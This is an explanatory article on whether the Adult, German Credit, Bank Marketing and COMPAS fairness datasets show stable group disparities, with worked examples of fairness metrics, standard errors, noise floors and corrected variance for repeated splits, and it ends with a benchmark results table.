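# Do Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS show stable bias across runs and data splits?

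## The four datasets and how group disparity is measured

Fair machine learning studies whether predictive models produce different results for different groups of people, and how to reduce the differences. A protected attribute, such as sex, race or age, defines the groups. In most experiments, researchers train an ordinary model on a public dataset about people, measure a difference between groups in the model's predictions, then apply a bias-reduction method and measure again. The datasets Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS appear in much of this work.

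The disparity measured on German Credit can change with the random choices made in an experiment, such as how the 1,000 records are divided into training and test data. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary neural network on the dataset ten times with different random choices. The difference between men and women in the share predicted to be good credit risks averaged 7.36 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.35. A single run could therefore have given a difference of 3 points or nearly 12, each one standard deviation from the average.

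In *Tackling Documentation Debt*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to June 2021. Adult was used in 118, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35 and Bank Marketing in 19. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) still criticized the field's narrow choice of datasets in *Bias Begins with Data*, and the experiments in *FairRF* (2026) use all four of these datasets.

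### The datasets

Adult comes from the 1994 United States census. Each row describes one person by features such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The file has 48,842 rows, but many researchers drop the 3,620 with missing values, which leaves 45,222. The choice of version hardly affects comparisons by sex. In the full file, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earn over $50,000, compared with 31.3% and 11.4% in the reduced file and 30.9% and 11.2% in a version of 46,443 rows used in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025). Comparisons by race are rougher because most papers merge everyone who is not white into one group. In the reduced file, 28.3% of Asian and Pacific Islander people earn over $50,000, compared with 26.2% of white people and 12.6% of Black people.

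German Credit is much smaller and older, covering 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The label records whether the borrower paid every instalment on time. Fabris and colleagues explain that the bank had already judged all of them creditworthy and that the compilers deliberately oversampled bad loans, so the 30% of bad risks in the file is not the bank's real failure rate. Papers compare borrowers aged 25 and under with older ones, or men with women, although the coding of sex in the file is unreliable.

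Bank Marketing covers a Portuguese bank's direct marketing campaigns between 2008 and 2013. The task is to predict whether a client subscribes to a term deposit, which about 11% did. Researchers commonly use a version with 41,188 rows; a second version has 45,211. The usual protected attribute is age, but papers define the age groups differently. Some compare clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, while others, such as *FairRF*, split clients at 25. Han and colleagues' smaller age group has roughly 1,070 people, about half as many as the group outside 25 to 60. Some researchers also drop rows with missing values, which leaves 30,488 rows, as in *FairlyUncertain* (2024).

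The choice of age cutoff matters because young and old clients both subscribe more often than those in between. Among clients outside the 25 to 60 age range, 33.9% subscribed, compared with 10.1% of those inside it. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets the cutoff at 25 and reports subscription rates of 18.75% for the young and 11.1% for the rest among clients whom the bank last contacted between January and August. For September to December, the rates are 57.3% and 19.0%, but the young group has only about a hundred clients.

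The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data in 2016 to audit that tool, using 2013 and 2014 records from Broward County, Florida. The label records whether police arrested the person again within two years. ProPublica's filtering reduces the data from 7,214 rows to 6,172, of whom 3,175 are Black and 2,103 white, and 4,997 are men and 1,175 women. Papers on fair machine learning generally train a new model to predict the second arrest, so the disparities they report are those of their own model, not the commercial tool.

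| Dataset | Origin | Rows | Positive label | Protected attribute | Smaller group | Base rate, smaller group | Base rate, larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | US census, 1994 | 45,222 | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 14,695 women | 11.4% | 31.3% |
| Adult | US census, 1994 | 45,222 | Income over $50,000 | Race | 6,319 non-white | 15.8% | 26.2% |
| German Credit | German bank, 1973–75 | 1,000 | Good credit | Sex | 310 women | 64.8% | 72.3% |
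| German Credit | German bank, 1973–75 | 1,000 | Good credit | Age | 190 aged 25 or under | 57.9% | 72.8% |
| Bank Marketing | Portuguese bank, 2008–13 | 41,188 | Subscribes to deposit | Age | 1,978 under 25 or over 60 | 33.9% | 10.1% |
| COMPAS | Broward County, 2013–14 | 6,172 | New arrest within two years | Race | 2,103 white | 39.1% | 52.3% |

The base rate in the table is the share of a group whose recorded label is positive. The rates for Adult and Bank Marketing follow from the counts in *Fairness Constraints* (2015), and those for German Credit from *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023). The group sizes for COMPAS come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), and its base rates from *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). *Debiasing Credit Scoring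 using Evolutionary Algorithms* (Kingsman, 2021) mistakenly swaps the two age groups in Bank Marketing, and good and bad credit in German Credit, as the group totals in the other sources show.

The positive label is the desirable outcome in Adult and German Credit, but in COMPAS it is an arrest. Some papers reverse the COMPAS label so that positive means no arrest, which applies to 60.9% of white and 47.7% of Black defendants. This reverses the direction of the difference in base rates but doesn't change its size.

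### Baseline models, splits and runs

A baseline model is trained only for accuracy, with no fairness correction. Han and colleagues use a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons and call it ERM, short for "empirical risk minimization", the standard name for fitting a model to its training data. Kingsman, like Simson and colleagues, uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability.

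A split is a random division of a dataset's rows into one part for training and one for testing. Kingsman uses 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing; other papers use 70% and 30%. A new split changes both the people the model learns from and the people it is tested on. A number called the training seed fixes the random choices made during training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. A run is one model trained and tested with one split and one training seed. Han and colleagues changed both the split and the seed between their ten trials, so their standard deviation of 4.35 points combines the two sources of variation.

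### The metrics, worked on one example

Imagine a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, tested on 100 people in group A and 50 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, and the model predicted repayment (true positives) | 45 | 15 |
| Repaid, but the model predicted default (false negatives) | 15 | 10 |
| Defaulted, but the model predicted repayment (false positives) | 10 | 3 |
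| Defaulted, and the model predicted default (true negatives) | 30 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The base rates are 60% in group A (60 of 100 repaid) and 50% in group B (25 of 50).

The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups in the share of people predicted positive. If a model predicts repayment for 55 of 100 people in group A (55%) and 18 of 50 in group B (36%), the gap is 19 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity or statistical parity. Some papers instead divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives 36/55, or 0.65, in this example, and often compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold from American employment guidelines.

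Judging stability depends heavily on whether a paper keeps the sign of the gap. Le Quy and colleagues keep it, so their measure runs from −1 to 1 and its sign shows which group is disadvantaged. Kingsman takes the absolute value. If one run favours men by 5 points and the next favours women by 5, the signed gaps average zero and the absolute gaps average 5. An average of absolute gaps can therefore look like a steady disparity even when the favoured group changes from run to run.

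Unlike the selection-rate gap, error rates take into account whether the predictions were right. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label (here, those who defaulted) whom the model predicted positive. It is 25% in group A (10 of 40) and 12% in group B (3 of 25). The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label (here, those who repaid) whom the model predicted negative. It is 25% in group A (15 of 60) and 40% in group B (10 of 25). The model would therefore refuse loans more often in group B than in group A, both to people who repaid and to people who defaulted.

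The equal-opportunity gap compares only the people whose recorded label is positive. If a model approves 75% of those who repaid in group A and 60% in group B, the gap is 15 points. It is always the same size as the gap in false negative rates. Because it excludes people with negative labels, it is calculated from fewer people than the selection-rate gap. A test set with 20% of German Credit contains about 38 borrowers aged 25 or under. About 22 of them have good credit, so changing the prediction for one of those 22 moves the group's true positive rate by about 4.5 points.

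Papers differ in how they combine the gap in true positive rates (15 points) and the gap in false positive rates (13 points) into an equalized-odds gap. Le Quy and colleagues add the two, which gives 28 points out of a possible 200. Taking the larger gives 15, and averaging them gives 14. Readers therefore need to know which formula each paper used to compare equalized-odds gaps between papers.

All of these metrics depend on a cut-off, since the model first gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and then predicts positive above some value, usually 0.5. The area between the groups' score distributions, which Han and colleagues also report, avoids choosing one. Let F_A(x) be the share of group A with a score of x or less, and F_B(x) the same share for group B. The metric is the area between the two curves, ∫|F_A(x) − F_B(x)|dx from 0 to 1. Suppose the model in the example gives only four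 scores:

| Score | People in A | People in B | F_A | F_B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| 0.4 | 25 | 16 | 45% | 64% | 19 points |
| 0.6 | 25 | 10 | 70% | 84% | 14 points |
| 0.8 | 30 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each difference holds until the next score, 0.2 higher, so the area is 0.2 × (0.12 + 0.19 + 0.14) = 0.09, or 9 points. The 19-point difference in the second row is the selection-rate gap at the cut-off of 0.5. The area is in effect the average size of that gap over all possible cut-offs, so it barely changes when one person's score moves from 0.49 to 0.51.

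Base rates give a reason to expect some of these gaps before anyone trains a model. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove a relation for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among all the people with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% have a positive label. They consider three kinds of disparity: a difference in average score between groups among people with positive labels, the same difference among people with negative labels, and miscalibration, where people with equal scores have different outcomes depending on their group. With suitable weights, the three add up to

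mean squared error × (the group's share of all positives − its share of all negatives).

If the model makes errors and the base rates differ, the product is not zero, so at least one of the three disparities must be nonzero. The terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the sum does not limit how large any single disparity can be.

The second factor follows from the label counts. Women make up 14.9% of high earners in Adult and 38.3% of everyone else, a difference of 23 points. In German Credit, they make up 28.7% of good risks and 36.3% of bad risks, a difference of under 8 points. The difference is between 11 and 13 points for borrowers aged 25 or under in German Credit, clients outside the range 25 to 60 in Bank Marketing, and Black defendants in COMPAS. The same amount of error therefore produces about three times as much total disparity by sex in Adult as in German Credit.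 Models make more errors on German Credit, which offsets part of this difference. However, the identity describes the population, and a small test set can still estimate a real disparity poorly.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Papers use "bias" to mean a difference in the recorded labels, a difference in a model's predictions, or an injustice in the world.

The difference in labels exists before any training. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) reports it as a ratio of favourable outcomes between groups, with confidence intervals. The ratio is 0.36 for Adult by sex (interval 0.34 to 0.38), 0.80 for COMPAS by race (0.76 to 0.84), and 0.79 for German Credit by age (0.69 to 0.90). The wide interval for German Credit means the size of the disparity is rather uncertain even in the labels.

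A model's predictions can differ between groups by more or less than the labels do. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* reports both cases, each on one split. A logistic regression trained on COMPAS had a selection-rate gap by race of 27.2 points, about twice the 13.2 points in the labels. The cut-off can cause this when one group's scores tend to fall just below 0.5 and the other's just above, because a modest difference in probability then becomes a large difference in yes-or-no predictions. On Adult, the gap by sex was 17.0 points, somewhat below the 19.5 in the labels. But the disparity was larger than in the labels when measured as a ratio. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates fell from 0.36 in the labels to 0.078 in the predictions, because the model predicted a high income for few people of either sex and for hardly any women.

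The measured disparity depends as much on the choice of attribute as on the choice of metric. Labels in Bank Marketing differ widely by age, but four ordinary models in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) had selection-rate gaps of only 1.75 to 2.63 percentage points between married clients and the others. A claim that Bank Marketing is biased can therefore be checked only if it specifies the attribute and the metric.

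Repeating an analysis with new splits or seeds tests whether a disparity in a model's predictions is stable. The labels in the full dataset stay fixed, although each test set contains a different sample of them. Stability does not establish whether a disparity is unjust, and Simson and colleagues warn that metrics cannot fully capture fairness. A model could reproduce the income gap in Adult on every run, but this would not show how much of the gap came from discrimination by employers. Similarly, the arrests in COMPAS depend on how police act as well as what defendants do.

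## Statistical theory: how large a gap chance alone produces

A test set is a sample, so the gap measured on it differs from the gap in the wider population even when the model stays the same. A measured gap is evidence of a disparity only if it is larger than sampling alone typically produces. The size of the gap produced by sampling depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. On test sets with 20% of the rows, chance alone produces an average selection-rate gap of under 1 percentage point for Adult by sex and over 5 percentage points for German Credit by sex.

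### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model would predict positive for a share p of everyone in a group, and the test set contains n members of that group. Each prediction counts as 1 or 0 and has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent predictions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A gap is the difference between two such averages, taken over separate people, so the two variances add. The standard error is the square root of the sum:

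SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove that the distribution of the measured selection-rate gap approaches a normal distribution with this standard error as the test set grows. When the test set is large, about 95% of test sets give a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

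For German Credit, 20% of the rows means about 62 women and 138 men. The formula also needs the share predicted positive, which follows from two results that Han and colleagues report for their neural network. Its accuracy was 75.4%, so false positives and false negatives together made up 24.6% of borrowers. Its F1 score, defined as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives, was 83.0%. Solving for TP gives 60.1%. Since 70% of borrowers are good risks, false negatives were 9.9% and false positives the remaining 14.7%. The network therefore predicted good credit for 60.1% + 14.7%, or about 75%. If that rate were the same for women and men,

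SE = √( 0.75 × 0.25/62 + 0.75 × 0.25/138 ) = 0.066, or 6.6 points.

A test set of this size could easily show a 10-point gap in favour of either sex when the model has no true gap. The 62 women account for 69% of the variance in the measured gap, because the smaller group's average is less certain. The imbalance is extreme in Han and colleagues' grouping of Bank Marketing, with about 214 clients in one age group and 8,024 in the other. The 214 account for 97% of the variance, so adding thousands of clients to the larger group would hardly improve the estimate.

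The same formula applies to the equal-opportunity gap, except that n₁ and n₂ count only people with positive labels, and p₁ and p₂ are true positive rates. An Adult test set contains about 2,939 women, but only 334 earn over $50,000. Han and colleagues' results imply a true positive rate of 59%, which gives the equal-opportunity gap between men and women a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the selection-rate gap. For Black and white defendants in COMPAS, it is 4.7 points, compared with 3.1. For Bank Marketing clients inside and outside the 25 to 60 age range, it is 4.7, compared with 1.4. Ferrara and colleagues also found wider intervals for equal opportunity than for selection rates on Adult and COMPAS.

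German Credit is an exception, with a standard error by sex of 6.5 points for equal opportunity and 6.6 for selection rates. Equal opportunity compares only borrowers with a positive label, but most borrowers have one, so the groups shrink less. The model approves 86% of these borrowers, and rates near 0 or 1 vary less between samples than rates near a half, which roughly offsets the smaller groups. False positive rates are much noisier. A test set contains only about 22 women and 38 men with bad credit, and the model approves roughly half of them, so the standard error of that gap is 13 points.

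### Why absolute gaps average above zero

If the true gap is zero, signed gaps tend to cancel over many test sets, but absolute gaps do not. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is

√(2/π) × SE ≈ 0.8 × SE.

This average is the noise floor. For German Credit by sex, it is 0.8 × 6.6, or 5.3 points. Repeating the experiment does not lower it, because the average of many absolute gaps converges to 5.3, not zero. Even when there is no true disparity, a single absolute gap exceeds the floor in 42% of test sets, so a researcher with only one run should use the stricter limit of 1.96 standard errors, which is 13 points for German Credit by sex and 1.7 for Adult by sex.

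The inflation shrinks as the true gap grows, because fewer samples fall on the wrong side of zero. The absolute value of the measured gap averages 1.17 standard errors when the true gap is one standard error, and 2.02 when it is two. On German Credit, where one standard error is 6.6 points, a true difference of that size between men and women would appear as 7.7 points on average. The gap of about 17 points by sex in Adult is roughly 20 standard errors from zero, so taking its absolute value makes no practical difference.

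Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this upward bias affects summary measures of disparity in general. They examined six measures that combine many groups' results into one number, including the difference between the best and worst group and the average distance from the mean. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true disparity, and the error grew when there were more, smaller groups. An attribute with many categories can therefore look more unfair than one with few, even if the true disparities are equal.

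For the variance between groups, they derived the size of the error. If σₖ is the standard error for group k, and there are K groups,

expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) × Σσₖ².

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. With two groups, the equation implies that the squared measured gap exceeds the squared true gap by SE² on average. A measured gap of 10 points on German Credit by sex suggests a true gap of about √(100 − 44), or 7.5 points. A measured gap of 6 points gives a negative number under the square root, which Lum and colleagues treat as zero.

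The bootstrap does not solve this problem by itself. It resamples the test data with replacement to imitate drawing new data, then uses the spread of the results to form an interval. But the original sample already contains noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 repetitions, neither the ordinary intervals nor those that subtracted the sampling noise once ever included the true value of zero. Intervals that subtracted both sources of noise included it 99.7% of the time.

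They then trained gradient-boosted decision trees on Adult and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated a clear disparity for both attributes, while the doubly corrected intervals included zero. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, and people over 85 made up 0.1%. The result is a reason for caution when comparing many small groups, but it does not weaken the evidence for a selection-rate gap between men and women in Adult. An interval that includes zero also does not establish that the true positive rates were equal.

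### The noise floor for the four datasets

The table assumes a random 20% test set and the group sizes in the full files. It also assumes the share of positive predictions implied by Han and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores. All standard errors assume a true selection-rate gap of zero.

| Dataset and attribute | People in the test set | Share predicted positive | Standard error (points) | Noise floor (points) |
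|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 38 aged 25 or under, 162 older | 75% | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| German Credit, sex | 62 women, 138 men | 75% | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| COMPAS, sex | 235 women, 999 men | 36% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 421 white, 635 Black | 38% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Bank Marketing, age as Han and colleagues group it | 214 in the smaller group, 8,024 in the larger | 8% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 396 outside 25 to 60, 7,842 inside | 8% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
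| Adult, race | 1,264 non-white, 7,781 white | 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Adult, sex | 2,939 women, 6,105 men | 19% | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Comparing Black defendants with everyone else, instead of only with white defendants, changes the COMPAS figure slightly. The groups then contain 635 and 599 defendants, the standard error is 2.8 and the noise floor is 2.2.

The standard error also changes if the true gap is not zero, because the two groups then have different rates. With Han and colleagues' average gap of 10.9 points for Bank Marketing by age, the model would predict a subscription for about 19% of the smaller group instead of 8%, which raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.7 points. For Adult by sex, the standard error falls from 0.9 to 0.75 points, because the model predicts a high income for only about 8% of women. The standard error that assumes no gap is the right one for the noise floor, but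 the one based on the observed rates is better for judging how precisely a test set measures a real gap.

Another reason the Bank Marketing entries are the least certain is that the F1 score varied by 11 points between runs, so the number of clients predicted positive must have varied a good deal too. If the true share predicted positive were 6%, the standard error for the grouping with 214 people would be about 1.6 percentage points. If it were 10%, the standard error would be about 2.1 points.

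The noise floor is inversely proportional to the square root of the test set's size, so halving it requires testing on four times as many people. A 30% test set would lower every entry by about 18%. For German Credit by sex, the floor would fall from 5.3 to 4.3 points.

For equal opportunity by sex, the floor is 5.2 points in German Credit and 2.3 in Adult. When the equalized-odds gap is the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates, their floors also add. With no true disparity by sex, that sum would average about 16 points on German Credit and about 3 on Adult. An equalized-odds gap of 15 points can therefore be strong evidence of disparity on Adult but no evidence of it on German Credit.

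### One run and the average of many runs

Papers that repeat an experiment usually report an average and a standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how far a typical run lies from the average, so it indicates how much to trust one run. The standard error of the mean describes the uncertainty of the average, so it is the right figure for judging whether a gap exists on average. For J independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by √J. Han and colleagues report a standard deviation of 4.35 points for German Credit by sex. Ten independent runs with that standard deviation would have a standard error of 1.4 points.

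But repeated splits of one dataset are not independent. Two random 20% test sets from German Credit share 40 of their 200 people on average, and the two training sets share about 640 of their 800. If the file happens to contain unusually few creditworthy women, that chance shortage affects every split. Dividing by √J therefore makes the average look more certain than it is.

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction for this. Suppose each of J results has a variance σ² and any two have a correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

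σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

Researchers cannot observe σ² directly, so they calculate the sample variance S² of the J results. On average, S² equals only σ² × (1 − ρ), because whatever the splits share does not make their results differ. Dividing the variance of the mean result by σ² × (1 − ρ) shows that S² must be multiplied by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) to estimate that variance.

The correlation is unknown, and Nadeau and Bengio proved that no general method can estimate the variance of the average without bias from the test results alone. They approximated the correlation by assuming that the result for each test person does not depend on which other people were in the training set. Then ρ equals the test set's share of all rows, and the estimated variance of the average is

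S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train).

With ten splits and 20% of the rows used for testing, the corrected multiplier is 1/10 + 20/80 = 0.35, so the standard error of the mean is √0.35 = 0.59 times the standard deviation. Without the correction, the multiplier is 1/10 and the standard error is 0.32 times the standard deviation. The correction therefore makes the standard error 1.87 times as large. For a standard deviation of 4.35 points, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.6 points.

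Additional splits help less and less, because the multiplier is already down to 0.26 with 100 splits and never falls below 0.25. For German Credit by sex, sampling error alone therefore leaves the average gap uncertain by about 3.0 points, even with unlimited splits. The formula for a single gap gives the same 3.0 points for a test on the whole file, which contains only 310 women. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in brain imaging, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times. The corrected standard error was about 4.8 times the uncorrected one, and only more subjects could strengthen the evidence much further.

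In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the correction removed most of the false positives. They drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset and tested hypotheses about the error rates of two classifiers. A valid test at the 10% level should reject a true hypothesis in at most 10% of samples. The test that treated the splits as independent rejected true hypotheses far more often, while the corrected test's rejection rate stayed close to 10% or below it.

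The correction is an approximation, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes the multiplier as heuristic. The approximation works best when a slightly different training set barely changes the predictions. Nadeau and Bengio expected this of fairly simple models but warned that decision trees can change a lot when the training data changes slightly. They developed the method for average errors, but a gap is the difference between two group averages, and the group sizes vary slightly from split to split.

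Cross-validation divides the data into K parts and tests on each part in turn. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of its variance is unbiased for every kind of data. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) identifies a setting with many variables and at least three parts in which the correction overstates the variance, although the uncorrected test understates it whenever the results are positively correlated. The same paper points out that no change to the variance fixes an interval if the estimate is not normally distributed. Absolute gaps near zero have this problem because their distribution is cut off at zero. An interval for the average gap should therefore use signed gaps where a paper provides them.

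Runs that differ only in their training seed are more seriously dependent, because they all use the same test set. Averaging over seeds therefore removes none of the error from sampling the people in it. If the 62 women in a German Credit test set happen to have weaker applications than women in general, ten seeds can all produce nearly the same gap, with a small standard deviation. The multiplier of 0.35 does not apply here, because it assumes a new split for each run.

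Even the variation between seeds depends partly on the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) proves that the variance in measured accuracy between training runs is, on average, larger than the variance in the models' true error. Two networks can be equally accurate on the whole population but make mistakes on different people, so their measured accuracy can differ on a small test set.

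### Tests that adapt to group size

Auditors often compare a gap with a fixed threshold, such as 10 percentage points. A fixed threshold ignores sample size, so its false alarm rate differs between groups. With a 20% test set and no true disparity, the gap in German Credit would exceed 10 points in about 13% of test sets by sex and about 20% by age. The gap by sex in Adult would almost never exceed 10 points. Auditors using this threshold would also fail to report a true gap of 5 points in Adult, although it is more than five standard errors from zero.

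Ferrara and colleagues replace the threshold with a hypothesis test whose requirements depend on group size. The procedure first counts the people predicted positive and negative in the group, and those predicted positive and negative among everyone else. If all four counts are at least 30, it divides the gap by its standard error (a Wald test). At the usual 5% level, it reports a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

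The Wald test fails in very small groups because it estimates the standard error from the observed rates. If a model predicts negative for both members of a group of two, the observed rate p is zero, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the group adds nothing to the estimated standard error. One Adult test set contains such a group, two girls under 18 whose recorded race is "other". The Wald interval for their gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is much too narrow for a group of two. A bootstrap gave the same interval because resampling two negative predictions produces only negative predictions.

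For these cases, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian test. They start by treating all combinations of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible, then update this distribution with the observed counts. A computer draws many combinations from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the gaps. They report a disparity only if that range excludes zero. For the two girls, it ran from −19.0 to +48.8 points, which much better reflects how little two predictions can establish. The initial assumption affects the result for groups this small, but it matters less as the counts grow.

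The cut-off of 30 is a convention, but the results on Adult did not depend on it much. The total number of disparities reported over all subgroups and splits was 1,159 with a cut-off of 1, 1,118 with a cut-off of 5, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every cut-off between 10 and 1,000.

Some groups are too small for the test to detect a disadvantage, whatever the model predicts. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this range of group sizes a "no-power zone". If a model predicts negative for half the population, at least 9 members of a group of 10 must receive negative predictions for the test to detect a disadvantage. If the model predicts negative for 90%, the test cannot detect one in a group smaller than 35, even if every member is predicted negative. The second case resembles Bank Marketing, where models predict that few clients of any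 age will subscribe.

Ferrara and colleagues tried the procedure on COMPAS and Adult. They randomly split each dataset 20 times, with two thirds of the rows for training, and trained gradient-boosted trees on each split. They tested groups defined by race, age and sex, and by combinations of these attributes, and compared the results with a fixed threshold of 10 points.

In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the fixed threshold in roughly half of the 20 splits, but the size-adaptive test found insufficient evidence of a disparity in all 20. In another small subgroup, the gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but the intervals were too wide to exclude zero. The methods disagreed in the opposite direction for a large Adult group, whose gap was below 10 points but statistically distinguishable from zero. In another Adult group, both methods' results varied between splits, so adapting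 to group size does not make every conclusion stable.

The consistent answer for the small COMPAS subgroup reflects insufficient data and is not evidence that the model treated the subgroup equally. In very large groups, by contrast, the test can detect a gap too small to matter. An auditor who tests 100 groups at the 5% level should also expect about five false alarms if no true disparities exist. Because the procedure treats each split separately, auditors also need a rule for deciding whether a disparity persists across runs.

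### A three-part test of stability

A disparity is stable if it passes three checks, on its direction, its distance from the noise floor and its precision.

The direction check requires the same group to have the higher rate in every run, or in nearly every run when there are many. With no true gap, ten independent runs would all agree in direction only 0.2% of the time. Ten splits of the same file with 20% test sets would agree about 4% of the time, because their results have a correlation of 0.2. Agreement across splits is therefore weaker evidence of a true gap than agreement across independent runs. Many papers report only absolute gaps, so the check cannot be applied directly, but if the average gap is several standard deviations above zero, a reversal in any of ten runs is unlikely.

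The average absolute gap should be at least twice the noise floor, or 1.6 standard errors. At that size, taking absolute values inflates the average by only about 3%. The absolute selection-rate gap should therefore average at least about 10.6 percentage points for German Credit by sex, 12.4 for German Credit by age, 4.9 for COMPAS by race and 1.4 for Adult by sex. For Bank Marketing by age, the threshold is about 3.0 with Han and colleagues' grouping and 2.2 with the 25 to 60 range.

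The precision check uses the corrected standard error of the mean. For ten splits with 20% test sets, a 95% interval extends 2.26 × 0.59, or 1.34, standard deviations on each side of the average. The factor is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only ten results. With signed gaps, the interval must exclude zero, which requires an average more than 1.34 standard deviations from zero. With absolute gaps, the whole interval must lie above the noise floor, because chance alone produces absolute gaps above zero. Runs that change only the seed cannot pass this check, however closely they agree, because they contain no information about other test sets.

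The labels in German Credit differ by 7.5 points between men and women. A model that reproduced exactly this difference in its predictions would have an average absolute gap of about 8.4 points in 20% test sets, below the required 10.6, even though the disparity is real. With 310 women in the file, an experiment of this kind can establish a large disparity by sex but will usually miss one the size of the difference in the labels.

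## Repeated runs: which datasets show a consistent disparity

Han and colleagues ran their baseline ten times on every combination of dataset and protected attribute to find out which datasets are suitable for testing fairness methods. The selection-rate gaps in Adult and COMPAS were large and steady. Bank Marketing showed a real gap between age groups on average, but a single run was an unreliable measure of it. The gap between men and women in German Credit was no larger than chance could produce.

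### The experiment and its records

The network did not receive the protected attribute as an input, so any disparity had to come through other features, such as occupation or marital status. Han and colleagues put numerical features on a common scale, turned each category into its own yes-or-no column, and trained for 150 steps. Each step used 1,024 rows for Adult and Bank Marketing but only 32 for German Credit and COMPAS. If a step means one batch of rows, the COMPAS network was trained on 4,800 rows in total, slightly less than one pass through 80% of the file, and the German Credit network made about six passes through its training data.

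The paper describes its setup inconsistently in places. One appendix gives the initial learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the network's weights, as 0.001, and another gives it as 0.01. The dataset summary lists sex and race as the attributes for Bank Marketing, but the results are for age. The summary's group ratio of 1 to 37.58 also does not fit the 25 to 60 age range, which would give about 1 to 20. It probably reflects a split at age 25, the default in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit. For COMPAS, the summary lists only age, with a ratio of 1 to 4.25, but the results are for sex and race. The file has 4.25 men for every woman, so "age" is evidently a mistake for "sex".

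The paper reports a total of 910 runs, although ten runs for each of 29 dataset-attribute pairs would make only 290. The project's code repository, *Fair Fairness Benchmark* (GitHub account ahxt), lists 190 baseline runs on tabular data and 720 on images, which add up to 910. The 190 runs amount to ten for each of the 19 tabular pairs, so the results for the four datasets are based on ten runs per pair. The total apparently leaves out the two pairs from a text dataset, since Han and colleagues gave the same figure in their 2023 preprint, before they added that dataset.

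### Results for the four datasets

The table gives the average gap over ten runs in percentage points, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign.

| Dataset and attribute | Selection-rate gap | Area between score distributions | Equalized-odds gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.67 ± 0.69 | 18.36 ± 0.71 | 14.16 ± 3.12 | 7.93 ± 2.88 | Biased |
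| Adult, race | 12.23 ± 0.72 | 12.59 ± 0.60 | 13.12 ± 2.65 | 8.81 ± 2.93 | Biased |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.43 ± 2.48 | 5.80 ± 1.12 | 19.67 ± 6.02 | 11.54 ± 4.73 | Biased |
| COMPAS, race | 16.83 ± 3.48 | 8.15 ± 1.12 | 29.03 ± 6.66 | 20.05 ± 3.95 | Biased |
| Bank Marketing, age | 10.88 ± 4.27 | 10.64 ± 1.63 | 10.71 ± 5.68 | 6.16 ± 4.90 | Biased, large spread |
| German Credit, age | 12.20 ± 6.02 | 10.01 ± 1.63 | 17.97 ± 10.71 | 8.26 ± 6.12 | Biased, large spread |
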